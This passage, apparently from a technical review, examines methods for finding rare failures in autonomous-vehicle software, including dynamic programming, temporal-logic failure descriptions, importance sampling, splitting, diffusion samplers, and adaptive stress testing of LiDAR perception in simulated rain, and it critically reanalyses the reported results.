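The products add up to v(s), about 0.0008. The solver draws the major speed-up 63% of the time, although a real driver would speed up that much once in 1,000 steps. The solver draws no disturbance 12% of the time, because some collisions begin with an undisturbed step.

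To see that this gives the right distribution, multiply the sampling probabilities over a run of n steps. Each v in the middle appears once above the line and once below, so it cancels:

$$\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\frac{p(x_t\mid s_t)\,v(s_{t+1})}{v(s_t)} = \frac{v(s_n)}{v(s_0)}\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

If the run ends in a failure, v(sₙ) is 1, and the result is f(τ), the run's ordinary probability divided by the overall probability of failure. If the run ends safely, v(sₙ) is 0, so the solver never draws it.

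The method needs more access to the simulator than AST, which never has to read the state. Dynamic programming must be able to set the simulator to any state, and the state must include everything that affects what happens next. The modified IDM has no memory, so positions, speeds, lanes and signals are enough. If the car used a tracker, the state would also have to include the tracker's estimates, which would make the problem much larger.

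### From two cars to five

To keep the calculation finite, Corso and colleagues limited each vehicle's position to 15 values and its speed to another 15. With two lanes and a signal that is on or off, one vehicle has 15 × 15 × 2 × 2 = 900 possible states. A computer can easily handle the 900² = 810,000 joint states of two vehicles, but five vehicles have 900⁵, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, which is far too many to compute.

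They therefore split the five-car scene into four problems, each with the car under test and one other vehicle. Together these have only 3.24 million states. But the four answers cannot simply be added up, because the vehicles affect one another. The car may stop for the first vehicle and so never meet the second, or one vehicle may be stuck behind another. A neural network combines the answers instead:

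$$\tilde v(s) = w_0(s)\,v_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\,v_i(s^{(i)})$$

Each vᵢ is the failure probability from one two-car problem, and s⁽ⁱ⁾ is the part of the state that describes those two cars. The weights w add up to 1 and depend on the situation, so the network can give the most weight to whichever vehicle matters most at the moment. The network learns the extra estimate v_base from scratch, for cases that none of the two-car problems describes well.

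The network is trained on runs of the full five-car simulation, with disturbances chosen using its current estimate of v. These runs contain far too many rare disturbances, so the training multiplies each outcome by the ratio of its real probability to its sampling probability. For instance, a major speed-up that has a real probability of 0.001 but is drawn 63% of the time contributes a factor of 0.001/0.63, or about 0.0016.

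The number of possible disturbances also multiplies with each added driver. Four drivers with seven options each have 2,401 combinations per step, so Corso and colleagues let only one driver deviate at a time, which leaves 28 options. This excludes collisions that need two drivers to deviate in the same step, but two drivers can still deviate in consecutive steps, 0.18 seconds apart.

### What the left-turn tests found

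Corso and colleagues compared their method with three others. Monte Carlo sampling draws disturbances at their assumed probabilities. Uniform importance sampling draws all disturbances equally often. The cross-entropy method adjusts the sampling probabilities to favor disturbances that have produced failures. The log-likelihoods in the table are averages over failures, and values closer to zero mean more ordinary driving.

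| Method | Two cars, failure rate | Two cars, log-likelihood | Five cars, failure rate | Five cars, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| Uniform importance sampling | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming, with learned weights for five cars | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

Their method found about 20 times as many failures as Monte Carlo with two cars and 200 times as many with five. They describe the gain over importance sampling as one to two orders of magnitude. That is true for the cross-entropy method, but the gain over uniform sampling was only about threefold with two cars and sevenfold with five. However, the failures found by uniform sampling included many unnecessary rare events. The comparison did not include AST.

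If v were exact, every run from a state where a collision is possible would end in a collision. Failure rates of 16.7% and 22.2% therefore suggest that the estimates of v are fairly rough, although some starting positions in the two-car test may have allowed no collision. The likelihoods also suggest rough estimates. The two-car figures appear to be averages per step, since a uniform draw from the seven disturbances has an average log-probability of −5.27. If so, the difference between −0.31 and −0.66 over ten steps would make a typical failure from dynamic programming about 30 times less likely than one from Monte Carlo sampling.

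The failure rates also exclude the computation needed to find v. Trying each disturbance once from each of the 810,000 two-car states takes about 5.7 million simulation steps. In that many steps, Monte Carlo sampling could complete about 140,000 runs of 40 steps and find more than 1,100 collisions. Dynamic programming is therefore a poor choice for the two-car test alone, but it becomes a better choice when failures are much rarer or the tester can reuse the two-car results in many scenes.

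In the two-car example, the other driver speeds up early in the run, after the automated car has judged the gap from the earlier speed. In the five-car example, the last vehicle on the left turns its signal on but drives straight ahead. The automated car pulls out in front of it because it treats the signal as proof that the vehicle will turn. The other driver is partly to blame, but a simple remedy is for the automated car to wait until a signalling vehicle also slows down for its turn.

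### Describing failures in temporal logic

A thousand sampled collisions are still only a thousand lists of disturbances, and somebody has to work out what they have in common. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched directly for short descriptions of failures. They used signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that change over time. It combines comparisons such as "acceleration is below 1 m/s²" with "and", "or" and "not", and adds "always" and "eventually" over a chosen stretch of time. One of the formulas they found is

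$$\square_{[0,\,0.36]}\; a_{\text{maj}}$$

The other driver makes a major speed-up at every step from the start until 0.36 seconds, which the paper counts as the first two steps.

The search uses genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas by copying good ones, combining parts of two and changing parts at random. Corso and Kochenderfer began with 1,000 random formulas and ran 30 generations. To score a formula, the program draws sequences of disturbances that satisfy it, runs them in the simulator, and rewards likely sequences that end in a collision. Waiting for random sequences to match a strict formula would take too long, so the program turns the formula into limits on individual steps. For "eventually brakes hard", it picks one step for the braking and leaves the other steps unconstrained.

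They tried three starting conditions for the left turn. The baseline was uniform importance sampling.

| Normal outcome | Description of the failure | Failure rate with the description | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car turns before a vehicle 29 m away at 10 m/s | Other driver speeds up hard in the first two steps | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| Car waits for a vehicle 29 m away at 20 m/s | Other driver toggles the signal in the first step, then goes straight | 99.4% | Misprinted |
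| Car waits for a vehicle 43 m away at 29 m/s | Other driver toggles the signal or brakes hard in the first two steps | 16.4% | 0.18% |

An engineer who reads the second description can go straight to the code that relies on turn signals. The third description is less reliable, possibly because toggling the signal in both steps turns it off again.

These descriptions also give a minimum for the probability of failure, which Corso and Kochenderfer did not calculate. From the second start, the other driver toggles the signal in the first step with a probability of 0.001, and 99.4% of those runs end in a collision, so the car must fail in at least about 0.1% of all runs from that start. From the first start, two major speed-ups in a row have a probability of one in a million, so that description accounts for almost no risk. The reported likelihoods, 0.78 for the first start and 0.82 for the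 second, do not show this difference. They seem to be the average probability of a single step, which stays high if most steps are undisturbed.

For the crosswalk, Corso and Kochenderfer started a pedestrian 4 m from the lane's centre, walking at 1.5 m/s. They modelled the pedestrian's accelerations as a Gaussian process, in which values close together in time tend to be similar. The correlation lasts about 0.4 seconds, so the pedestrian can speed up or slow down smoothly, unlike in the original crossing test.

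With small sensor errors, the pedestrian walks at an almost constant velocity under the best formula, with accelerations of 0.019 and −0.026 m/s². This is the same collision that Koren and colleagues found from 4 m in 2018. With larger sensor errors, the pedestrian slows slightly and veers, while the car mismeasures the crossing speed by 0.26 m/s throughout. Both formulas caused a collision in every run, while importance sampling caused one in 13% and 8% of runs.

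The crosswalk formulas are less informative than those for the left turn because they fix exact accelerations for the whole run, and so describe almost a single path. An engineer would learn more from a formula that covers a range of paths, such as any pedestrian who keeps a steady pace from a given distance.

### Comparing three driving policies

A tester can also use failures to choose between cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* compares three driving policies in six situations based on common types of crash, including two turns at a T-junction, a highway merge and a crosswalk. Two of the policies, the IDM and the Princeton model, are similar formulas for following traffic. The third uses model predictive control, which plans the next second or two of driving, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. The solver added errors to the vehicles' positions and velocities.

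The comparison covers impact speed as well as the number of collisions, so it needs many failures for each policy. Ordinary tree search was rather slow to find them. When an IDM car approached a stopped vehicle on a highway, only 7.5% of runs ended in a collision. The team then trained a neural policy to cause collisions and used it instead of random draws to choose the disturbances beyond the tree. This raised the rate to at least 98%, and the collisions were more probable than those the neural policy found alone.

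Moss (2021), in *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, got a smaller gain in a similar scene from much less data. He trained simple classifiers to recognise a collision from the final distance and closing speed, and added their output to the AST reward. With only three collisions in the training data, the classifiers raised the failure rate from 0.4% to between 11% and 15%, although the results varied widely between repeated searches.

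| Driving policy | Failure rate, all six situations | Failure rate, left turn | Average closing speed at impact (simulator units) | Risk score, ease of failure weighted by 10 | Risk score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 87.7% | 99.7% | 1.05 | 74.3 | 13.2 |
| Princeton model | 71.6% | 40.9% | 0.93 | 48.5 | 10.1 |
| Model predictive control | 33.1% | 5.7% | 2.46 | 39.0 | 22.9 |

The planner based on model predictive control crashed least often but hardest, perhaps because it had no limit on its acceleration. The risk score combines seven measures, four of how severe the collisions are and three of how easily the search finds likely ones. This planner has the lowest risk of the three when ease of failure is given ten times the weight of severity, but the highest when the weights are equal.

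A company could therefore change which car looks safest by changing the weights. The score also depends on the order in which the seven measures are listed, which has no meaning for safety. This is because the score is the area of a figure with the measures as its corners, and that area depends on the products of neighbouring measures.

An IDM car crashes in 87.7% of left turns, merges and crossings when a trained adversary chooses the sensor errors. This is not its crash rate in ordinary driving, even with the same noisy sensors. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns more generally that some studies report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real outcomes.

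### Estimating the probability of failure

Importance sampling can turn a biased search into an estimate of the real failure probability. If the search draws N sequences from its own distribution q, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\tau_i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}$$

A failure that the search makes 100 times more common than it really is gets a weight of 1/100. With the exact sampling rule from the left-turn test, the ratio p/q equals the true failure probability, v(s₀), for every failure, so a single run would give that probability exactly. In practice v is only approximate, and Corso and colleagues left estimating the failure probability this way to future work.

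A poor choice of q can cause serious errors, because a search that keeps producing one unusual kind of failure may never draw the common ones. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) partly addresses this problem with an estimator whose error is bounded, at a stated confidence, for a finite number of samples.

Adaptive multilevel splitting avoids q altogether. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied it to a car changing lanes on a highway, with detection errors modelled on real LiDAR data. They wrote four traffic rules in signal temporal logic, which also provides a number for how close a run has come to breaking a rule. The method works as follows:

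1. Simulate 250 ordinary runs and measure how close each one came to a violation.
2. Discard the 25 safest, and set a threshold that all the others have passed.
3. Replace each discarded run by copying one of the others up to the moment it passed the threshold, then simulating the rest again with new random errors.
4. Repeat with stricter thresholds until the runs reach actual violations.

Each round keeps 90% of the runs, so the estimate is 0.9 raised to the number of rounds, times the share of runs that break the rule at the end. Innes and Ramamoorthy checked the results against 100,000 random simulations.

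| Traffic rule | 100,000 random runs | Splitting | 250 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0 |

Splitting's estimates were close to the reference values for the first three rules, but its estimate for the rarest violation was about seven times the reference value. Repeated estimates for that rule also varied by several times their average, and the reference value is based on only about five violations.

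The comparison with 250 random runs overstates the advantage of splitting. To reach a probability of 0.2%, splitting needs about 59 rounds, each with 25 partial runs, for a total of roughly 1,700 full or partial runs. The same number of random runs would probably contain three or four violations, enough for a crude estimate. At 0.0048%, splitting would need about 2,600 runs, and the same number of random runs would most likely contain no violations. Splitting therefore has the most to offer at the lower probability, although its estimates were also worst there.

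Importance sampling did far worse in the same test. A version that learned its own sampling distribution, q, estimated the first probability at 0.0007%, more than 1,000 times too low. For the rule about holding up traffic, it found more violations as training went on, but its estimate kept falling, apparently because it had converged on a few very unlikely violations.

Subset simulation also breaks a rare event into more common steps. A probability of one in a million, for example, becomes six steps of one in ten. The method typically uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small random changes to dangerous scenarios and keeps those that are still dangerous enough. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that includes industry engineers' views, companies already use similar techniques. The engineers said the main difficulty is the number of variables in a realistic scenario.

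### Sampling many kinds of failure

Diffusion models can handle more variables. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) repeatedly train a diffusion model on its own most dangerous samples so that each round produces still more dangerous ones.

They tested the diffusion model on five problems, including a car at an intersection with errors in 96 measurements, and compared its samples with 1,000 failures from random simulation. They measured coverage, the share of these failures that had a generated failure close by. The diffusion model had better coverage than AST and the cross-entropy method on every problem. The difference was clearest for a simulated lunar lander. About 67% of the diffusion model's runs failed, and they covered 88% of the failures from random simulation. AST's runs failed more often,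 at 91%, but covered only 3%, so a high failure rate can make a search look more thorough than it is.

At the four-way intersection tested by Wang and colleagues, the share of failures that the diffusion model covered depended on where the other vehicle came from. It covered 90% when that vehicle came from the opposite direction and 80% when it came from the same road as the car. When the vehicle came from the left, the model covered only 43%, which was still more than the cross-entropy method's 24%. Collecting the real failures for this comparison took three weeks of random simulation on a computer cluster. That would be impractical for most real systems, so a tester would not know how many of the failures the model had missed.

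The trade-off between the number and variety of failures also appears in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), which tests a commercial truck planner. AST caused collisions in 94.6% of runs, while a diffusion model caused them in 3.1% but found failures that were more likely and more varied.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses the same kind of model inside the car's planner, so that the car can account for possible failures as it drives through an intersection. A single model for all directions did not work because failures with an oncoming vehicle were so much more common that they dominated the training data, and the model missed the others. The researchers had to train a separate model for each direction.

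## Stress testing LiDAR detection, tracking and prediction in simulated rain

*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) looks for failures in the car's perception, whereas a failure in the crossing and left-turn tests is an event on the road, usually a collision. Its version of AST keeps every road user's path unchanged and corrupts the car's LiDAR data with simulated rain. It searches for the most likely disturbance that makes the software lose a nearby vehicle or badly misjudge where that vehicle will go.

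The traffic comes from nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives cut into 20-second scenes. The LiDAR scans the surroundings 20 times a second with 32 laser beams, and the dataset marks each object's true position with a 3D box. At each step, the solver disturbs the next recorded scan and passes it to the software, and the test compares the software's estimates with the true boxes. The solver again uses tree search over random seeds. The penalty for a scene without a failure is fixed, so it gives the solver no measure of how close the scene came to a failure.

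### From laser points to a predicted path

The system under test has three modules, which researchers often use as baselines on nuScenes. The first, the *PointPillars* detector (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018), divides the ground into small squares (16 cm wide in the original settings) and groups the laser points above each square into a column. A small neural network computes features for each point and keeps only the largest value of each feature in the column. The columns together form something like an image seen from above, and an ordinary image network predicts boxes around the vehicles.

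The detector estimates a vehicle's heading in two parts. Lang and colleagues trained it to fit the angle of a box, and measured the error in that angle by its sine. The sine of 180° is zero, so a box that points backwards scores as well as a correct one. A separate classifier predicts which end is the front, and if it is wrong, the heading is off by 180°.

The detections go to AB3DMOT, a tracker that Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*. It predicts each tracked vehicle's position by assuming constant velocity, matches the predictions to the new detections, and takes a weighted average of each matched pair. It starts a new track only after several detections in a row, and deletes a track after several frames without a match.

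If the detector misses a vehicle for a moment, the tracker continues the vehicle's path in a straight line. This works well on a straight road but not in a turn. If a car takes a curve with a 12 m radius at 6 m/s, the tracker's estimate of its position is 2 m off after about 1.2 seconds.

If the tracker's heading differs from a detection's by more than 90°, the tracker also turns its own heading by 180° before averaging the two. Otherwise, averaging a forward heading with a backward one would leave the box sideways across the road. The rule helps on the usual tracking benchmarks because a reversed box overlaps the true vehicle exactly as well as a correct one. But it also means that one reversed detection can reverse the track immediately.

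The predictor relies heavily on that heading. *CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) treats prediction as a choice from a set of possible paths, each of which gets a probability. Fewer than 2,000 six-second paths were enough to come within 2 m of every path in a sample of 20,000. *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020) explains that the network's input is a picture of the surroundings, rotated so that the vehicle's heading points up. If the heading is wrong by 180°, the picture is upside down and all the forward paths lead backwards.

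A car driving straight at 8 m/s travels 48 m in six seconds. The reversed forecast puts it 48 m behind its starting point, an error of 96 m. The picture also includes the vehicle's recent positions, which could reveal the mistake, but Phan-Minh and colleagues designed the network assuming that its tracker is good enough for self-driving.

### What counts as a perception failure

Delecki and colleagues count a tracking failure when a vehicle's estimated position is more than 2 m off or the tracker loses the vehicle. They count a prediction failure when the predicted path ends more than 15 m from where the vehicle actually went. In a first test on a single car, they applied this limit to the most probable path. In the larger rain test, a prediction failure required all five of the most probable paths to miss by more than 15 m. They did not count vehicles that already met one of these criteria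 without any disturbance.

They chose 15 m to catch cases in which the software wrongly predicts what a driver intends to do, and suggest that manufacturers and policymakers set the limits in practice. But distance is a rough measure of intention. An average speed error of 2.5 m/s produces a 15 m error over six seconds even if the predicted manoeuvre is right, while a forecast that puts a car 3 m to the side, in the wrong lane, is well within the limit. The definition also doesn't account for where the vehicle is, so losing track of a car far behind counts as much as losing track of the one in front.

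### Fifteen missing points

The single-car test used no rain. The researchers picked one vehicle, which was turning left and gradually disappearing behind something else, and let the solver delete laser points inside its box. Each point had a probability θ of 0.1 of going missing, independently of the others. If the box contains m points and n of them disappear, the probability of that particular pattern is

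$$p = \theta^{\,n}(1-\theta)^{\,m-n}$$

At first the solver deleted points in every frame. It gradually shifted to leaving most frames unchanged and deleting 15 points from the front of the car in a single frame. The detected heading then turned by almost 180°, and CoverNet predicted that the car would drive in the opposite direction.

For comparison, Delecki and colleagues adapted an attack from *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2019). Many networks for laser data, including PointPillars, keep only the largest feature values, so their output depends on a small set of critical points. The attack uses the network's internal values to find these points and deletes them until the network gets the object wrong. In one example from the original paper, a network classified a man in a winter coat as a plant after the attack deleted 32 of 2,048 points.

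On the turning car, the attack deleted 112 points in total, some in every frame, and the detector never found the car. Each extra missing point replaces a factor of 0.9 with a factor of 0.1, which makes the pattern 9 times less likely. If both methods had the same number of points available, the attack's 97 extra points make its pattern less likely by a factor of

$$9^{112-15} = 9^{97} \approx 10^{93}$$

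This result is less impressive than it looks, because the attack was designed to hide the car in every frame, without accounting for likelihood. Failing to detect a car is also usually worse than getting its heading wrong.

The most likely pattern of missing points is also atypical. Under this model, a car with 100 points loses about 10 of them in an average frame, and all 100 survive only about once in 38,000 frames. A sequence of untouched frames followed by one with 15 missing points has a high score because each individual pattern with more missing points is less likely, although there are vastly more such patterns. An engineer can still learn from this sequence that the heading may depend on a few points at the front of a car.

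### How the rain model changes a scan

For the larger test, the solver used LISA, a weather simulator from Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*. It takes a scan from clear weather and a rain rate, and decides what would have happened to each laser pulse. The returned power from an object at range R with reflectivity ρ is, in arbitrary units,

$$P_0 = \frac{\rho\,e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2}$$

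Here α measures how much light the rain removes per metre, and the factor of 2 is there because the light travels to the object and back. LISA then places random drops in the beam, with sizes typical of that rain rate, and calculates the power each drop would send back. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Lost point:** neither the object nor any drop returns enough light for the sensor to detect, so the point disappears.
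- **False point:** a drop returns more light than the object, so the sensor reports the drop's position.
- **Noisy point:** the object returns the most light, but the point is dimmer and its distance slightly wrong.

False points mostly appear close to the sensor. With the beam width that Kilic and colleagues used, a 2 mm drop at 2 m returns nearly four times as much light as a car with a reflectivity of 0.3 at 40 m. Lost points are more common far away. The weakest signal the simulated sensor can detect is the return from a surface with a reflectivity of 0.9 at the sensor's maximum range, which they set to 120 m. A surface at 80 m therefore needs a reflectivity of at least 0.40 to be detected in dry air, and about 0.64 in rain of 30 mm per hour.

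Delecki and colleagues changed LISA to accept a seed and return the log-likelihood of the result. The solver could choose rain rates of 20, 30 or 40 mm per hour in one version of the test and 5, 10 or 15 in another. Even in the lighter version, two of the three rates count as heavy rain, which US forecasters define as anything above 7.6 mm per hour. The likelihood accounts for how the drops affect the laser points, but apparently not for how often it rains that hard.

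### Results from 123 scenes

The team ran the test on all 123 clear-weather scenes in the nuScenes validation set. AST and random search used the same rain model and had up to 2,000 iterations per scene. The adversarial attack had up to 100 iterations and could delete only points inside the true bounding boxes of other vehicles.

| Failures counted | Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the vehicle, as printed | Points moved or removed in the whole scan | Observations before the failure |
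|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and prediction | AST, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.041% | 4.1% | 7.5 |
| Tracking and prediction | Random search, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047% | 3.9% | 12.2 |
| Tracking and prediction | AST, lighter rain | 31.7% | 0.027% | 4.0% | 8.6 |
| Tracking and prediction | Random search, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.031% | 3.5% | 13.9 |
| Tracking and prediction | Adversarial attack, no rain | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% | 5.8 |
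| Prediction only | AST, lighter rain | 29.3% | 0.077% | 3.4% | 9.5 |
| Prediction only | Random search, lighter rain | 21.9% | 0.052% | 3.2% | 16.5 |

In heavy rain, AST found failures in twice as many scenes as random search, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Its advantage in lighter rain is less certain: AST found failures in 39 scenes and random search in about 27. For prediction failures alone, the lighter-rain figures are 36 and about 27, a difference that could be chance if the two sets of results were independent. AST took 90 minutes per scene on a desktop computer and random search took 60, so random search could have made 50% more tries in the same time.

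These percentages are the share of scenes in which a search of up to 2,000 tries found at least one failure for at least one vehicle, so they don't measure how likely rain is to make the software fail.

The adversarial attack found the most failures but was the slowest, at 200 minutes per scene. Delecki and colleagues argue that its results are unlikely to occur in real rain because it removes so many points from individual vehicles. According to the printed figures, it removed about 200 times as large a share of the vehicle's points as AST did in heavy rain.

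The figures for the rain tests may have the wrong unit, however. If AST removed only 0.041% of the points on a vehicle, a car with 500 points would lose about one point every five observations, which seems too few to cause most of the failures. If the printed numbers are fractions instead of percentages, the share is 4.1%. This would match the 4.1% disturbance in the whole scan, as expected if rain falls everywhere. The attack would then have removed only about twice as much as AST.

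All the failures in the combined test were tracking failures. The predictor needs a track, and the disturbances usually caused a tracking failure before a bad forecast could appear. The researchers therefore ran a separate test that ignored tracking failures. AST and random search both found prediction failures, while the attack found none. The failures AST found were generally more likely, though this may be partly because they were shorter, averaging 9.5 observations against 16.5 for random search.

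In one prediction failure, the software wrongly predicts that another car will cut in. The car with the LiDAR is waiting at a traffic light when the car next to it on the left starts to drive straight ahead. The software predicts this correctly without rain, but in the rain that AST found, the detected boxes make the other car appear to be turning right. The five most probable predicted paths are then all wrong, and the most probable one cuts across in front of the waiting car.

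Delecki and colleagues note that such an error could make a car brake hard for no reason, which might get it hit from behind. In this scene the car is standing still, so the error would probably only delay it in moving off. The test cannot show how the car would respond, because the software has no planner and the recorded car does the same thing whatever the software predicts. The results therefore include no collisions, and no evidence that any of these failures would cause one.

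### How closely simulated weather matches real weather

The ranking of failures depends on the rain model, and Kilic and colleagues had some evidence that theirs is too harsh. They trained three detectors on clear scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and tested them in clear weather, simulated rain and real rain. The table shows mean average precision for vehicles at the easier of two difficulty levels, with 100 being perfect.

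| Detector | Clear | Real rain | LISA rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 40.0 | 28.9 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 42.2 | 35.4 |

Accuracy fell 1.3 to 2.1 times as much in simulated rain as in real rain, perhaps only because the simulated rain was heavier. Kilic and colleagues drew their rain rates from an exponential distribution whose mean appears to be 20 mm per hour, and did not report how hard it was raining in the real scenes. The simulated and real scenes also differed. Kilic and colleagues say that a proper check would need the same objects in the same positions with and without rain, and that no such public dataset existed.

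The detection threshold may also contribute. In dry air, the simulated sensor can detect a surface at 50 m only if its reflectivity is at least about 0.16. The published algorithm will therefore usually delete a point in the original scan at that distance with a recorded reflectivity of 0.1, however light the rain is, even though the real sensor evidently detected it.

LISA's rain affected PointPillars the most. On medium-difficulty cars in another dataset, KITTI, PointPillars' precision fell from 74.8 to 29.2, while PV-RCNN's fell from 79.4 to 56.3. Kilic and colleagues suggest that losing a few points can remove a whole column from PointPillars' input. The failure rates from the 123 scenes may therefore be higher than they would be with another detector. All three modules under test come from papers first released in 2018 and 2019.

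LISA is still in use; the drone dataset *LAMBDA* (2026) relies on it for LiDAR data in rain and snow. When Kilic and colleagues trained detectors with LISA's simulated rain, the detectors improved by 2.3 to 5.7 points on real rainy scenes. A simulator can be good enough for training detectors and still give the wrong relative probabilities, which matter much more in AST.

A model of airborne particles can even get the direction of snow's effect on detection wrong. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five detectors on two sets of real winter scans, from Michigan and Canada, and found that car detection improved when more snow was falling. The falling snow did some harm, since filtering it out of the Michigan scans raised average precision by 6.72%, though filtering made almost no difference in the Canadian scans. But cars in heavier snow also returned more laser points,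 which outweighed the harm.

Yang and Bos attribute the extra points largely to snow lying on the cars, which makes them slightly bigger and scatters light back to the sensor from angles at which smooth paint would reflect it away. They have not yet tested this for pedestrians, who are smaller and collect less snow. LISA simulates snow much as it simulates rain, with particles in the air and nothing on the cars. An AST search that used LISA for snow would therefore look mainly for cars with missing points, although cars in the real scans had more points as the snow got heavier.

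Newer simulators learn from real bad weather. In *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) combined a neural network with physical rules for how light fades. Their simulated scans came close to the brightness patterns in real rain and snow, and detectors trained on them did about as well as detectors trained on real data. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) converts clear nuScenes scans to rainy ones and compares them with real rainy scans, but only visually. Real data still has an advantage for training. In *WILD SAM* (2026), detectors that also learned from real bad-weather scans consistently beat those whose only bad-weather data was simulated.

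Better training has limited benefit once rain has removed an object's shape from the scan. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reviews methods that clean up scans, train more robust detectors or adapt them on the road, and finds that they often stop helping when the laser data are badly corrupted. Its own method adds radar, which weather affects less. A car with radar and cameras might not have made the mistakes that AST found in a LiDAR-only system.

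### End-to-end driving and sensors that respond to the car

Delecki and colleagues next wanted to test end-to-end perception, in which one network replaces the separate modules. Many researchers now train a single network to also plan the car's path from raw sensor data. They usually test these networks with preset types of bad weather, without searching for the most likely sequence that causes a failure.

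*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that two such systems, UniAD and VAD, stayed close to the reference paths when their sensor data was corrupted. But in extreme weather, a relative measure of their collisions rose to 907.69%. Evidently a small error in distance can be dangerous, which is a good reason not to define failures by distance alone. UniAD and VAD use camera images, so these results provide little evidence about LiDAR in rain.

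Some of these systems can adjust themselves while driving. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), this reduced the average collision rate in simulated snow from 6.58% to 3.43% for the planner ST-P3 and from 0.97% to 0.84% for UniAD. However, UniAD's rate for the first second of driving rose from 0.38% to 0.48%. AST could still test a system like this if the simulator restored the original network before each run, so that the same seeds reproduced the same failure.

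A simulation can show whether a perception failure causes a crash only if the sensor data change when the car brakes or steers. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts the common benchmarks by how fully they meet this requirement. In the first version of NAVSIM, the system plans once from recorded data and the scene does not react. The second version adds artificial follow-up views that depend on the first plan. Bench2Drive is fully interactive but uses the CARLA simulator's computer graphics, while NVIDIA's AlpaSim generates realistic sensor data as the car drives.

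Several recent systems can generate LiDAR data as a simulation runs. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) describes a model that produces scans in real time from each position the car's actions take it to. Waymo's simulator (2026) generates matching camera and LiDAR data, responds to driving actions, and changes the weather according to written instructions. A tester could use such a tool to continue the simulation after the false cut-in and see whether the car brakes. Waymo's *creating an all weather driver* (2025) says the company also tests winter driving on public roads and closed courses.

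However, weather generated from a text prompt is hard to calibrate. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) changed only the weather in the description of one highway scene and generated the scene three times for each of ten conditions. Rain cut the share of laser pulses with a valid return from 58.7% to 43.4%, a fall of 26%. Drizzle, fog and a hurricane each cut it by 18 or 19%. A real hurricane should cut valid returns far more than drizzle, and more than ordinary rain. With LISA, a tester can at least set a rain rate and compare it with weather records.

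These simulators also lack a reliable likelihood model. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven video models produce each possible future as often as it happens in real traffic. They gave each model the first two seconds of 200 real drives, generated 16 continuations of each, and measured quantities such as the gap to the car in front. If a model's probabilities were correct, the real value would fall outside the range of the 16 continuations 11.8% of the time. It fell outside in 28 to 61% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, the car in front braked in the real drive but in none of the 16 continuations.

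The study covered camera video, not LiDAR, but the problem matters for any AST search that takes its probabilities from such a model. The search would treat braking by the car in front as almost impossible, even though it is ordinary. A tester could avoid this by using the generated data only as sensor input and taking the probabilities from a separate model of traffic and weather.

Computing time is another obstacle, because AST needs thousands of runs. *FlowSim* (2026) saves time by skipping the images and predicting the values that the driving network would have computed from them. On nuScenes and NAVSIM, the rest of the network behaved about as it does with simulated images, and often closer to the reference. This approach would suit a search over other drivers' behaviour, but it is less suitable for rain, because rain degrades the sensor data that FlowSim leaves out.

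Changing the sensor simulator can show how much the choice of simulator affects a test. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) ran the same driving policy in AlpaSim with one simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and another that generates new images, keeping the traffic, physics and starting positions the same. Any difference in how the car drives then comes from the simulated sensors. A tester could similarly check an AST failure by replaying it with a second rain model to see whether the software still fails.

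## From simple simulators to high-fidelity ones

The crossing and left-turn tests use low-fidelity simulators, which move people and cars around a flat road and give the driving software a list of their positions, sometimes with errors added. These simulators are fast, but a company's driving software takes camera images and laser scans as input, and many of its faults may depend on that data. A high-fidelity simulator generates sensor data at every simulation step, models the vehicle's dynamics in detail and can run the real driving software, all of which makes it much slower.

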